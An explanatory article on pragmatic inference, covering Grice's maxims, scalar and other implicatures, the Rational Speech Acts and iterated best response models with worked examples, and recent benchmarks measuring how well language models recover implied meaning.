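# Pragmatic reasoning in language models: why they read literally and whether counterfactual self-training helps

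## What does it mean to understand more than the words say?

Pragmatics is the study of how context and speakers' intentions add to or change what words literally mean. Suppose one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and another replies "I wore gloves." The reply is literally about clothing, but most people take it to mean "no". *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and Biderman, 2022) uses this exchange to introduce a test of whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, make the same inference. Models often show a literal default, a tendency to choose the literal reading when a pragmatic one is available. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting this by training a model on its own reasoning about what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else. Any extra practice with implied meaning might work as well. To judge that,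 we first need some idea of how a listener gets from "I wore gloves" to "no".

### Grice's account

Most later work on that question starts from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the sentence, from what the speaker implicates. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it and can cancel without contradiction. In Grice's opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. The other person replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but has implied something more, perhaps that he is the sort of person to give in to temptation.

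Grice's explanation rests on the cooperative principle, which is people's assumption that each participant in a conversation will contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He placed four groups of more specific expectations, called maxims, under this principle.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
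- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

He thought these rules applied beyond language. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

A listener works out an implicature by looking for an assumption that would make the utterance cooperative. In the gloves example, the question was about fingerprints and the reply is about gloves. Nothing suggests that the speaker is refusing to answer. The reply would be irrelevant unless the speaker thought that wearing gloves settled the question, and gloves do stop fingers from leaving prints. The speaker can expect the listener to see this and does nothing to prevent it, so the speaker means "no". The listener uses the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and assumes that both parties have all of these.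 A listener who understood every word of the reply but didn't know that gloves prevent fingerprints would not be able to infer the answer.

Sometimes two maxims conflict. A traveller planning a route through France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be useful, most likely because the speaker lacks the evidence to be more precise. The speaker therefore implicates not knowing the town. A speaker can also break a maxim openly, which Grice called flouting it. In his example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job praising only the candidate's English and attendance. The teacher plainly knows more and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

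Grice required only that an argument of this kind could replace the listener's intuition. Listeners need not go through it step by step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry describes recognition as commonly automatic and effortless. The same entry also presents serious objections to the theory. One is that speakers can implicate things even when nobody presumes they are cooperating. For example, a defendant asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery may answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day, hoping to mislead the jury. Another is that a flouted maxim may alert the listener that the speaker means something else without determining what the speaker means.

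### Kinds of implied meaning

In a scalar implicature, a speaker's use of a weaker word implies that a stronger one does not apply. A listener who hears "Some of the students passed the exam" infers that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if all had. Grice called this kind of implicature generalized because "some" supports the inference in a wide range of conversations. A context-dependent implicature, usually called "particularized" after Grice, arises only in a particular situation. "I wore gloves" is one example. Another is "I have to work" in reply to "Are you going to Paul's party?", where the speaker means that she is not going. In reply to "What are you going to do today?", the same words could mean that she is going to work.

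Even scalar implicatures vary with the context and the words involved. The linguist Judith Degen took 1,363 sentences containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations and asked people how similar each was to a version with "some, but not all". *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. People tended to find the two versions close in meaning for "I like some country music", but not for "help them to appreciate some of the things that we have here". The inferences vary even more across other pairs of words. In an experiment by van Tiel and colleagues that Hu and colleagues also analyse, every participant inferred "not always" from "sometimes", but only 4% inferred "not hideous" from "ugly".

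Presupposition is information that a speaker takes for granted rather than puts forward. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The usual test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) entry explains, is whether the presupposition remains when you negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" both still presuppose the earlier stockpiling. Implicatures typically do not survive these changes.

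With an indirect request, the listener has to recognise what the speaker wants done. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about ability, but a guest who answers "yes" and keeps eating has not understood the request. The philosopher John Searle argued, in the publisher John Benjamins's summary, that the question works as a request because a person making a request must assume that the hearer can comply, and the question is about that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry suggests that conversational implicature can account for such cases, so the boundary between indirect requests and implicature is not sharp.

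A speaker who says "some" or "I wore gloves" means what the words say and something more. In irony and metaphor, the speaker does not mean the literal content at all. Grice's example of irony is "X is a fine friend", said of a man who has betrayed the speaker's secret to a business rival, to an audience that knows about the betrayal. The obvious interpretation is that the speaker means the opposite. This does not work for a metaphor such as "You are the cream in my coffee", because the opposite, that the person is not cream, is too obviously true. The listener instead looks for some way in which the person resembles cream.

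Metonymy refers to one thing by naming something closely associated with it. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a set of pragmatics tests for language models, gives the example "These are my hired guns", in which the guns stand for the people who carry them. Metonymy relies on a real connection, like the one between a gun and its owner, whereas metaphor relies on likeness. The effect of a literal reading depends on the kind of implied meaning. A listener who takes "some" literally gets a true but incomplete picture, while one who takes irony literally ends up believing something false.

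### Cancellation, and when the literal reading is right

A speaker can say "Some athletes smoke; in fact, all of them do" without contradiction, which would be impossible if "not all" were part of the meaning of "some". Cancellation also helps to distinguish implicature from presupposition. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he didn't steal all of them, but a speaker can cancel that implicature by adding "in fact, all of them". The sentence also presupposes that there was a knave, which the speaker can't sensibly go on to deny.

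Context can also cancel an implied meaning without an added clause. If Fred asks "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" and Gina answers "Some athletes smoke", she would normally convey that she does not know whether the rest do.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, measured how people respond when an implicature is cancelled. Each of their 271 implicatures had a follow-up remark that weakened or negated it. In one, taken from a telephone conversation, "Some places nail them for tax" is followed by "I think they all do that now." Participants rated how likely the implied belief was on a seven-point scale, with or without the follow-up. After adjustment for how each person used the scale, ratings tended to be above average without the follow-up and below average with it, as people weakened or gave up a belief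 that had only been implied.

A listener who infers "not all" from "some" has gone beyond what the words guarantee, and must be ready to withdraw the inference. If the burglar continues "but they tore on the window", the question about fingerprints is open again. If a surveyor has inspected half the houses in a street and reports that some have damp, "not all" does not follow, because the surveyor does not know whether the rest have it too. Speakers are also responsible in different ways for what they say and what they imply. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the party example, a woman who says "I have to work" when she does not is lying. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she has misled her friend without lying.

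A language model's literal answer is therefore a mistake only when the context supports the implied meaning and nothing cancels it. Test items have to establish that context in a few sentences. Park and colleagues acknowledge that extra background could sometimes support a different reading from the one a test treats as correct.

### What the speaker could have said instead

The maxim of Quantity already involves a comparison: "some" seems uninformative because "all" was available. An alternative is an utterance that the speaker could have chosen instead of the one actually used. Hu and colleagues spell out the reasoning for a speaker, Alice, who says that some of the students passed. It rests on three assumptions:

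1. Speakers generally try to be informative.
2. Alice knows all the results.
3. "All of the students passed" would have been relevant and more informative.

Given these assumptions, her choice of "some" suggests that she believes the "all" sentence is false. We cannot draw the same inference from the surveyor's report because the second assumption does not hold there.

Park and colleagues use the term counterfactual pragmatic reasoning for inferring what a speaker means from what they would have said had they meant something else. This reasoning applies well beyond "some" and "all". Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song. A reader who notices that the reviewer did not simply write "sang" concludes that the performance was dreadful. Formal models of conversation calculate such comparisons.

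It is hard to decide which alternatives count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists statements that are stronger than "Some athletes smoke" but that hardly anyone hearing it would infer to be false, such as "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke". "Some but not all" is also more informative than "some". A listener who reasoned that the speaker would have used the longer phrase if it were true would conclude that all athletes smoke, which is the reverse of the usual inference. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. To solve it, the listener needs not only to compare statements but also to have some sense of which alternatives the speaker was likely to have in mind.

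Hu and colleagues tested that idea by using language models to estimate how much a listener would expect the stronger word as an alternative. People drew the inference more often when the stronger word was more expected. But across different pairs of words, the relation was robust only when the researchers gave weight to other words of similar meaning. This suggests that listeners may contrast "big" with the idea of being very big, rather than with the word "enormous" itself.

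Implicatures may not all depend on alternatives to the same degree. When a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, Grice uses relevance to derive the implicature that the garage may be open, without mentioning anything else the passer-by could have said. "I wore gloves", as an answer to a question about fingerprints, looks similar. A listener could reason that a speaker who had left prints would hardly have given that answer, but only if the listener knows that gloves prevent fingerprints. If implicatures do differ in this way, practice at comparing alternatives should help more with "some", or with a reviewer's odd choice of words, than with indirect answers where the listener lacks a fact about the world.

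### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing one token after another. Ruis and colleagues compared models with different kinds of fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's initial training, and found that how well a model handles implicature depends partly on how it was fine-tuned.

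That first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Nobody labels what the writers meant, so anything the model learns here about implied meaning comes from patterns in the text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example responses, such as good answers to users' questions.

Preference tuning trains the model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses these pairs without first training a separate model to score responses.

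In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes those that get a higher score, or reward, more probable. GRPO, the version that Park and colleagues use, scores several answers to one prompt and rewards those above the group average. A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, but whether someone has understood a hint is harder to score reliably because it depends on context, the speaker's goals and social expectations.

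Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while thinking, before the final answer. In a trace, a model can write out the comparison between what a speaker said and what they would otherwise have said, and developers can then train the model on that text.

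## How do formal models of conversation derive an unstated meaning?

Grice explained why a listener may conclude "not all" from "some", but not how confident the listener should be. Formal models turn his argument into a calculation. Park and colleagues draw on two of them. Rational Speech Acts (RSA) is a probabilistic model in which listener and speaker reason about each other's choices. Iterated best response (IBR) is a game-theoretic model in which speaker and listener take turns choosing the best reply to each other's strategy.

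### Rational Speech Acts

An RSA model needs a list of possible states of the world, a list of utterances the speaker could choose, and a record of which utterances are true in which states. The calculation then has three steps. The notation, adapted from *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023), uses s for a state and u for an utterance.

Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ T(u, s) × P(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(s | u) − c(u)))

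Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

- L₀(s | u) and L₁(s | u) are the probabilities that each listener gives to state s after hearing u. S₁(u | s) is the probability that a speaker who knows s will say u.
- P(s) is the prior, the probability the listener gave to s before anyone spoke.
- T(u, s) is 1 if u is literally true in s and 0 if it is false.
- c(u) is the cost of saying u, such as its length or the effort of finding the words.
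- α (alpha) is the rationality parameter. The higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance.
- ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to": work out the right-hand side for every option, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

The literal listener rules out the states in which the utterance is false and weighs the rest by their prior probability. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the truth and that take less effort to produce. The pragmatic listener infers the states in which such a speaker would probably have chosen the utterance.

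Degen matches the parts of the model to Grice's maxims. The truth condition corresponds to Quality, the speaker's preference for informative utterances to Quantity, and cost to the part of Manner that concerns brevity. She adds that researchers usually treat the literal listener as a way to bring word meanings into the calculation, without claiming that such people exist.

### "Some" against "all"

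Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, work through an example in which a teacher knows the exam results and a listener knows only that at least one student passed. The listener thinks it equally likely that all of the students passed and that some but not all did. The teacher can say "some passed" or "all passed". The model assigns no penalty to either utterance and sets α to 1.

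| | All passed | Some but not all passed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "some" | 1/3 | 1 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 1/4 | 3/4 |

"Some" is true in both states, so the literal listener learns nothing from it. A teacher who knows that all passed can truthfully say "all" or "some". "All" would raise the literal listener's belief in the truth to 1, while "some" would leave it at 1/2, so the teacher says "all" 2/3 of the time and "some" 1/3 of the time. A teacher who knows that not all passed can only say "some", and so says it with probability 1. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares these two probabilities of hearing it, 1 and 1/3, and believes with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4, that not all passed.

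A more reliable speaker makes the inference stronger. For a teacher who knows that all passed, raising α to 4 reduces the weight of "some" from 1/2 to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, while the weight of "all" stays at 1. She therefore says "some" 1 time in 17, and the listener's belief in "not all" rises to 17/18.

Another round of reasoning also strengthens the inference that not all passed. With α again set to 1, the teacher now reasons about the pragmatic listener, who gives "all passed" a probability of only 1/4 on hearing "some". A teacher who knows that all passed then says "some" one time in five, and a listener who reasons about this teacher gives "not all passed" a probability of 5/6. Bergen and colleagues give the general rule for this example: if a listener's belief in "all passed" on hearing "some" is p, the next listener's is p / (2p + 1). The sequence runs 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, approaching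 zero without reaching it.

The inference depends entirely on the teacher being able to say "all" and saying "some" instead. If "some" is the only word available, she says it in both states, so the listener can't tell them apart and the belief stays at 1/2 however high α is.

The pragmatic listener's conclusion also depends on the prior. If "all" is available to the teacher again, but the exam was so easy that the listener gave "all passed" a prior of 0.9, a literal listener who hears "some" will still be 0.9 sure that all passed. The teacher therefore loses little by saying "some" when all passed, and does so with probability 0.9 / 1.9, about 0.47. The pragmatic listener's belief in "not all" rises from 0.1 to only 0.19, or 0.22 if α is raised to 4. Degen points out that researchers differ on whether the literal listener should use the prior at all. If only the pragmatic listener uses it,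 the belief in "not all" is 0.25 at α = 1. In each case, the pragmatic listener still thinks that all of them probably passed.

The same calculation covers implicatures that depend on a particular situation. Bergen and colleagues describe a scene with two green objects, a ball and an oddly shaped object that is hard to name. "The object I saw is green" suggests the odd one, because a speaker who meant the ball could have said "ball". Neither word is stronger in general, but in this scene "green" fits both objects and "ball" fits only one, just as "some" fits both exam results and "all" fits only one.

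### Iterated best response

*Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* (Franke, 2011) models conversation as a signalling game. The speaker knows the state of the world and sends a message, and the listener chooses an interpretation. Both score 1 if the interpretation matches the state and 0 otherwise.

A game like this usually has several stable solutions. For example, if everyone used "some" for "all passed" and "all" for "not all passed", communication would be perfect and nobody would gain by changing alone. Franke excludes such solutions by starting from players who follow literal meaning, then letting each side in turn choose its best reply.

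A literal listener who hears "some" guesses at random whether all passed or only some did. If all passed, this listener interprets "some" correctly half the time and "all" every time, so the speaker's best choice is always "all". After one round of this reasoning, a listener who expects the speaker to choose this way can be certain that a speaker who says "some" knows that not all passed.

Franke also starts the game with a literal speaker, who picks a true message at random. If all passed, this speaker says "some" half the time. On hearing "some", the listener should think "not all" twice as likely as "all". Since he has to choose one interpretation, he chooses "not all". Further rounds change nothing from either starting point.

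With equal priors, RSA and IBR favour the same reading for the same reason, but they differ in how players choose. The RSA speaker is more likely to choose the better utterance but not certain to, and the RSA listener assigns a probability to each reading. As α grows without limit, the RSA speaker approaches the IBR speaker, who always chooses the best option, and the 3/4 in the worked example approaches 1.

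Priors can increase the difference between the two models. With a prior of 0.9 on "all passed", an IBR listener facing the random truthful speaker compares 0.9 × 1/2 with 0.1 × 1, and takes "some" to mean that all passed. Further rounds do not correct this, but the game that starts from a randomly guessing literal listener still ends at "not all". Franke's simplified version avoids the conflict by assuming that priors are equal, or differ so little that they only break ties. He defends this by citing Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous, who argue that beliefs about which state is likely often seem to have no effect on this kind of inference.

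In *RSA vs IBR*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the forced choice. A listener who is two-thirds confident that not all passed has no reason to act as if they were certain, and would refuse a bet on it at poor enough odds. Schwarz shows that an RSA listener who stays two-thirds confident reaches the same final result a little later, because the next speaker will still choose the clearer word.

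The experimental evidence is mixed. Degen and Franke found that people were better at interpreting references than at producing them when the inference was complex, and worse when it was simple. Standard IBR, in which choices are all-or-nothing, does not predict this pattern. However, *The Interactive Best Response Paradigm* (2016) reports that Franke's model fitted people's choices best out of four theories for sentences with two scalar words, such as "Some of the girls found some of their marbles". For a single "some", RSA has the advantage that its answers are graded, like people's judgements.

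### What the speaker knows

The worked example assumed that the teacher knew the results. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, drop that assumption. The speaker in their model has seen only part of the situation and chooses the utterance that works best on average across the states she thinks possible.

Suppose the listener knows that the teacher doesn't know whether everyone passed. Because "all passed" might be false, and the logarithm in the speaker's equation gives a false utterance a utility of minus infinity, the teacher says "some" whichever state is real. The listener's belief that not everyone passed therefore stays at 1/2, as it did when "all" was not an available alternative. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the teacher knows the results, that belief rises to 3/5 at α = 1. This calculation models the case of the surveyor who has inspected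 only half the houses.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the prediction on 50 people. In one story, letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and three letters have arrived. Laura says on the phone how many she has looked at (one, two or all three) and that some have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks to show how confident they were in each.

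When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much more on two checks than on three, although the story had led them to expect a check in nearly every letter. When she had looked at only one or two, they bet no more on two than on three. This analysis left out trials in which the participant did not accept the stated limits on Laura's knowledge, for instance because they assumed she had found out some other way.

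A second experiment used numbers in place of "some". When Laura had looked at two of the three letters and said that one had a check, people largely ruled out three checks but not two, since the unopened letter might contain one. A rule that automatically turned "one" into "exactly one" would not produce this pattern.

IBR can represent the same uncertainty. Franke replaces states of the world with states of the speaker's mind, in which she believes that all passed, believes that not all did, or is unsure. From "some", the listener can then infer only that she does not believe that all passed. If he thinks she is somewhat more likely to be well informed than not, he concludes that she believes that not all passed. If he thinks she is more likely not to be well informed, he concludes that she doesn't know.

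### Longer ways of saying the same thing

"I got the car to turn on" and "I turned on the car" have roughly the same literal meaning, but only the first suggests that starting the car took more than turning the key. *That's what she (could have) said* (Bergen, Goodman and Levy, 2012) uses this as an example of a manner implicature, in which an unusually long or complicated expression suggests an unusual meaning.

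Basic RSA cannot produce this inference. If two sentences are true in the same states, the literal listener interprets them identically, so the speaker chooses between them only by utterance cost. The longer sentence's extra cost makes it less likely by the same factor in every state. That factor cancels when the pragmatic listener scales the probabilities to sum to 1, so both sentences get the same interpretation. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016) prove that this holds at every level of reasoning.

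Simple versions of IBR fail for a related reason. An ideal speaker never uses the longer sentence, so the listener has no basis for interpreting it. Franke and the linguist Gerhard Jäger add a rule for how listeners should treat messages they never expected to hear. That rule doesn't carry over to RSA, because an RSA speaker uses every true utterance at least occasionally.

Bergen and colleagues instead model a listener who is unsure exactly what the expressions mean. The listener considers several possible lexicons, or sets of word meanings, and averages over the speakers who might be using each one. Suppose that α is 3, and that the ordinary way of starting the car has a prior of 2/3 and an unusual way has 1/3. The short sentence covers both ways. The long sentence is equally likely to mean only the ordinary way or only the unusual way, and its cost in the model is 1 higher than the short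 sentence's.

A speaker who started the car in the ordinary way gains little from the long sentence, even if it names that way precisely, because the short one already suggests an ordinary start. She uses the long sentence about 14% of the time. A speaker who started the car in an unusual way would probably be misunderstood if she used the short sentence. If the long sentence names the unusual way, she uses it about 57% of the time. A listener who hears the long sentence combines these figures with the priors and raises the probability of an unusual start from 1/3 to about 2/3.

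The 2012 paper also tests whether people can make such comparisons without established words. Forty participants played a game in which one player sent the other either a triangle or an alien symbol to identify a pyramid or a cube. Listeners took the alien symbol to mean the cube every time, because a speaker who meant the pyramid could have sent the triangle. In a second game, with symbols that differed only in cost, players tended to match the most expensive symbol to the rarest object. People could not have learned either inference as part of the meaning of a word. Both games were very small, though, and players could see every alternative.

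### Who supplies the alternatives?

Listeners in real conversation aren't given a list of what the speaker might have said, and the formal models don't produce one. Franke describes his model as a theory of reasoning about alternatives, not of the alternatives themselves, and Bergen and colleagues choose theirs case by case. The choice can determine the result, since deleting "all" from the list of alternatives removed the implicature.

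Adding an alternative can do the same, as in the symmetry problem. Suppose the teacher has a third option, "some but not all passed", that is no harder to say than the others. A teacher who knows that not all passed now has a precise phrase for it, and says plain "some" only a third of the time, just like a teacher who knows that all passed. The listener's belief in "not all" therefore drops back to 1/2.

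Bergen and colleagues answer that the longer phrase costs more. At α = 1, the belief is 0.63 if the phrase costs 1 more than the other two and 0.70 if it costs 2 more, and it approaches the original 3/4 as the cost rises further. On this account, a modeller can admit any grammatical sentence as an alternative and let cost reduce the influence of the longer ones. This improves on a fixed list of word pairs, but Bergen and colleagues assume only that longer utterances cost more, and leave open what else determines cost. The account would also have to use cost to explain why listeners contrast "some" with "all" more readily than with other short words.

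Franke replies that the listener has to judge which alternatives the speaker was aware of and thought worth considering. Associations between words, their complexity and their meanings may all influence that judgement, and he doubts that any one of them determines it. Hu and colleagues found that people infer more when they have more reason to expect the stronger word, which fits this view. The finding also implies that much of understanding happens when the listener judges the alternatives, before the model's equations apply.

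The speaker's equation sums over all available utterances, and open conversation allows an enormous number of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, note that the calculation becomes intractable when the set of utterances is large or unlimited. They propose a speaker who chooses one word at a time, so each step compares only the possible next words.

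The word-by-word version also helps explain why English speakers often say "the red dress" when only one dress is in view, while Spanish speakers, who put the colour after the noun, do so less. An English speaker chooses "red" before reaching the noun, when it is as informative as "dress", whereas a Spanish speaker has already identified the object by saying "vestido" and can leave out the colour.

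The version in the paper does not save any computation, however, because it derives the meaning of a partial sentence from all the complete sentences it could become. It would save computation only if the model learned the meanings of partial sentences separately, as in earlier work by Cohn-Gordon and colleagues on image captioning. Degen still lists scaling up among the main challenges for RSA.

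### How far do people really reason?

Neither model has a built-in limit that matches how many rounds of reasoning people go through. Franke cites economics experiments in which most people playing a game for the first time reason through one or two rounds, and learn to go further only with practice. This barely weakens the explanation of "some", which needs just one round, but more elaborate implicatures can require more.

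Mayn, Duff and colleagues raise a more serious problem in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*. They told participants that a simple computer program would refer to objects by picking any true message at random. In a typical round the message was "green", which was true of a green square and a green triangle. The program had a message for "triangle" but none for "square", so it would send "green" every time it referred to the square but only half the time when it referred to the triangle. "Green" was therefore twice as likely to refer to the square.

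Most of the 79 people in the analysis divided their points equally between the two objects. Only one was classed as reaching the correct 2/3 in the first block of trials. Some participants then practised listing every message that was true of each object. They reached 95% accuracy at this but did not get better at using the lists to interpret the message.

Earlier studies found that most people do favour the square when they believe that a rational person sent the message. People apparently reason about a speaker's goal more readily than they weigh possible messages. RSA cannot separate these two kinds of reasoning, because any listener who reasons about a speaker automatically gets the probabilities of the alternatives right. The result also fits poorly with the IBR calculation that starts from a random truthful speaker, since its first step is the inference that participants failed to make.

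The core claim of relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986, is that listeners work out a non-literal meaning only when the result justifies the mental effort, according to Mayn's *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (2026). Mayn's experiments support a role for effort. People were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally when they thought a child, rather than an adult, had sent it. Performance also varied with logical ability and skill at reasoning about other minds, but not with working memory. She also found that visual features of the pictures in several earlier studies had let participants choose correctly without pragmatic reasoning, so those studies may overstate how much of it people do.

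Franke defends IBR as a description of idealised competence. He calls it "ludicrous" to suppose that people calculate through the whole sequence for every implicature. Grice similarly required only that an argument could replace the listener's intuition. This defence works if IBR is meant to explain which interpretation is reasonable, but not if it is meant to explain how people reach it or when they will make the effort.

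RSA modellers can partly meet the objection by letting the listener doubt whether the speaker is being pragmatic. Mayn and colleagues built such a model to explain the results with child speakers. But even when the listener is sure that the speaker is purely literal, the model predicts an answer of 2/3, and most people stay at 1/2.

### The comparison in a sentence

Park and colleagues reduce both models to a pattern in ordinary language. If the speaker had meant X, they would likely have said Y. They said Z instead, so X becomes less plausible and some other meaning, W, more plausible. In the exam example, X is that all passed, Y is "all", Z is "some" and W is that not all passed. The statement about what the speaker would have said corresponds to the speaker's equation, and the change in plausibility corresponds to the pragmatic listener's. A language model can write out this reasoning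 in a trace without anyone specifying a list of states or calculating a total, and Park and colleagues' training method depends on such traces.

The sentence leaves out numbers, and some of them can change the answer. "Likely" could stand for a probability of 2/3 if the speaker's α is 1, or 16/17 if it is 4. The pattern also omits the prior, so its wording stays the same even when the listener was already 90% sure that everyone passed and should remain fairly sure. Without costs, the pattern can also support the opposite conclusion: if the teacher had meant that not all passed, she would have said "some but not all"; she said "some", so perhaps they all did. The writer of the trace has to know which alternatives are natural, what the speaker knew and what was likely to begin with.

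Interpreting "I wore gloves" depends especially heavily on that background knowledge. Suppose a listener believes that people in gloves leave fingerprints only 5% of the time. After hearing this sentence, even RSA's literal listener will be 95% sure there are no prints, without considering what else the speaker could have said.

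## How well do current language models recover what a speaker means?

How close models come to people depends on the test. In 2023, GPT-4 scored within about four percentage points of the average person at judging whether a reply implied a plain "yes" or "no". Most models tested in 2026 still did clearly worse than people when a question's meaning depended on the situation, or when the exchange came from a real telephone call. Both results are uncertain, because models can get some test items right without reading the conversation, and people often disagree about others. The newest model tested in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so later models may do better.

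### Four tests and the early scores

Ruis and colleagues introduced their test, LUDWIG, with the exchange about gloves. It contains 600 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. In one example, Esther asks "Have you found him yet?" and Juan replies "They're still looking." The researchers write the exchange twice, ending once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes". The model passes if it gives the "no" version the higher probability. This rule is lenient, since a model that passes might write something else if it continued the sentence freely. Random guessing gets half the items right.

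In the first results, which are now dated, models that had only been pretrained scored about 60% or less when the prompt contained no solved examples. Most models fine-tuned on instructions written separately for each training example scored above 70%, and GPT-4 reached 82.3%. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 matched people, who averaged 86.2% in a sample of twenty, each answering a quarter of the items.

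Other tests cover meanings that "yes" and "no" cannot express. PragMega uses short stories with multiple-choice questions about indirect requests, irony, metaphor and similar phenomena. For example, an item might describe a woman who points at a full bag of rubbish and asks her husband, who is about to leave the house, "Are you going out?" One answer is that she wants to know his plans, but the correct one is that she wants him to take the rubbish with him. MetoQA, one of the 14 tasks in Sravanthi and colleagues' PUB collection, tests metonymy. For example, the model has to interpret "hired guns" as people.

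AltPrag comes closest to testing how models reason about alternatives. The model gets two replies that would both fit a conversation, and has to explain what a speaker would mean by each and why they might choose one over the other. If a friend asks how you liked her play, for example, you could say "I loved it" or "The costumes were wonderful", and a good explanation would point out that the second reply avoids judging the play. Grading such an explanation is harder than checking a "yes" or "no".

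### One question in several situations

In LUDWIG, each reply comes with a single conversation, so a model could do well by learning that "I have to work" usually means "no" and ignoring the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) guards against this by keeping the words fixed and changing the situation. For example, when a father sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he means that she should stop and do it. A panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is letting them know that she hasn't finished her own. A teaching assistant who asks it after just noticing that he posted the wrong assignment is hoping that nobody has started.

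Arai and Ren chose 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. They then gave GPT-4o a question and a purpose, such as scolding or offering, and had it write a situation in which the question would serve that purpose, along with the comment the speaker would be implying. GPT-4o could decline if no sensible situation existed. Each test item has five possible answers: the comment written for that situation, the literal reading of the question, and three comments written for other situations. Every wrong answer would be reasonable in another situation, so the wording of the question alone isn't enough to identify the right one.

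Arai and Ren had 62 human annotators, rather than GPT-4o, decide the correct answers. They kept an item only if at least four of the five people who saw it chose the same comment, which left 819 items. From these they picked 400 hard ones, on which models agreed less with the annotators or the annotators disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o had intended.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard items, with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 64%. GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each got 62%, and the small GPT-5 Nano got 45%. People averaged 88%, and random guessing would give 20%. These figures come from the paper's results table, but the introduction lists GPT-4o as the best model, with 76% against 89% for people. The discussion of the results matches the table, so the table's figures are safer to use.

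The gap of about 20 points partly reflects how Arai and Ren built the test. They chose the hard items partly because models had trouble with them, and GPT-4o reached 82% on the full set of 819 items. Also, if at least four out of five annotators chose the correct answer to every item, the human average cannot be lower than 80%, however hard the items are. The best model still falls 13 points short of that minimum.

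Models missed some implied meanings and also inferred some that people did not. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because the word "confidently" suggested condescension. In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn the music down, but the model chose an apology for not having considered the child's love of music.

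Arai and Ren describe these as recurring errors but give examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how common they are compared with overly literal answers. They matter for any attempt to make models less literal, because a model trained to look harder for hidden meanings could get better at interpreting "I wore gloves" and worse at interpreting the offer to carry the shopping. A test would reveal this only if it included items where the modest reading is correct.

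Arai and Ren also conclude that models are better at writing such situations than at interpreting them. When they sampled items in the ordinary way, GPT-4o's intended meaning matched the human consensus 81% of the time. They also had 16 people write situations for 64 combinations of question and purpose, and asked others to compare these with GPT-4o's. For "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" used as an insult, one person wrote about a husband asking his wife after a home-cooked meal had gone wrong, while GPT-4o wrote about a grown child mockingly asking a parent on seeing a messy dining area. Judges found GPT-4o's situations more novel in 37% of comparisons and the human ones in 22%, but the human situations more reliably led readers to the intended comment.

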